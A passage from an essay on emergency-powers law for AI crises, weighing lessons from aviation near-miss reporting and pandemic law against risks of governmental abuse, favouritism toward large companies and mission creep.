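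AI law could also borrow from aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rules that require companies to report near misses. A company is more likely to be frank about an agent it stopped in time if the report cannot be used to punish the company. But this protection should not extend to inquiries into a minister's use of emergency powers, because their purpose is to hold someone responsible.

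Some researchers have started to measure such preparations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets criteria for rating emergency readiness, including whether emergency plans cover AI, whether officials have held exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and whether they review incidents. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and the United Kingdom highest just before COVID-19, which suggests some caution about such ratings.

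### The case against the analogy

An emergency law for AI could be easier to abuse than one for epidemics. A government that declares an epidemic has to point to sick people, but AI is used so widely that officials could link it to almost any power cut, market fall or false rumour. Truby's definition would make this easier because it includes suspected AI involvement. His plan also has governments register trusted senders for emergency messages. A government like Orbán's could call an embarrassing video an AI attack and use emergency powers against whoever published it.

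Careful drafting can reduce this danger. The law could list the permitted measures, such as suspending a model, cutting off its computing power and demanding technical information, and exclude any restriction on speech, protest or elections. Truby himself wants the powers to be lawful, proportionate and open to review. None of this would stop a government whose loyal majority lets it rewrite the law, as Hungary's did. Such a government would be dangerous even without an AI statute, but it would be better not to give it a new pretext.

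Emergency powers could also entrench favoured companies. An official who suspends one company's model sends its customers to competitors, and the largest companies would probably supply many of the experts who advise on the decision. Published criteria would help, as would a rule that officials must treat models with the same capability the same way. Anthropic said in June that a Chinese model could find the same software vulnerabilities as its own, and officials issuing an order under such a rule would have had to explain why it affected only one company. A quick hearing before a judge would matter most to small companies, which cannot negotiate with the government every day. Large companies would still find the cost of reporting and inspections easier to bear, so the rules should apply only to developers of the most powerful models.

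Governments may also use emergency powers for unrelated ends, as American officials did with the Title 42 border expulsions. Requiring new evidence of the original danger at each renewal would make this harder, but only if legislators or judges were willing to reject weak evidence.

Chatham House calls COVID-19 the "failure mode" that AI governance must avoid, and prefers the response to the 2008 financial crisis as a model. In 2008, every major economy suffered at once, experts largely understood how the crisis was spreading, and central banks already had the authority to act. These are good reasons to build technical institutions before a crisis. But pandemic law offers more evidence than the financial crisis does about how emergency restrictions end and whether courts and parliaments can control them, partly because it failed often and in many ways.

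Some would rather prevent emergencies than respond to them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) discusses a licensing system, modeled on the American regulators of medicines and aircraft, that would require developers to make a safety case before starting development. This could prevent many emergencies and would give companies clearer rules than a sudden order, but it would not cover a stolen model or one built in a country without such a system. Mengesha agrees that prevention deserves priority but argues that even 99 percent reliability would let some failures through.

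The best reply to all these objections is that governments will act in a crisis whether or not they have a suitable law. The United States did so in June 2026, and its letter had no expiry date and very little outside review. A purpose-built statute could require an expiry date and more outside review. It might also lead governments to declare emergencies more often, since Bjørnskov and Voigt found that they were more likely to declare one when they stood to gain more power by it. That is a reason to keep the powers limited and to let people who do not exercise them decide whether to renew them.
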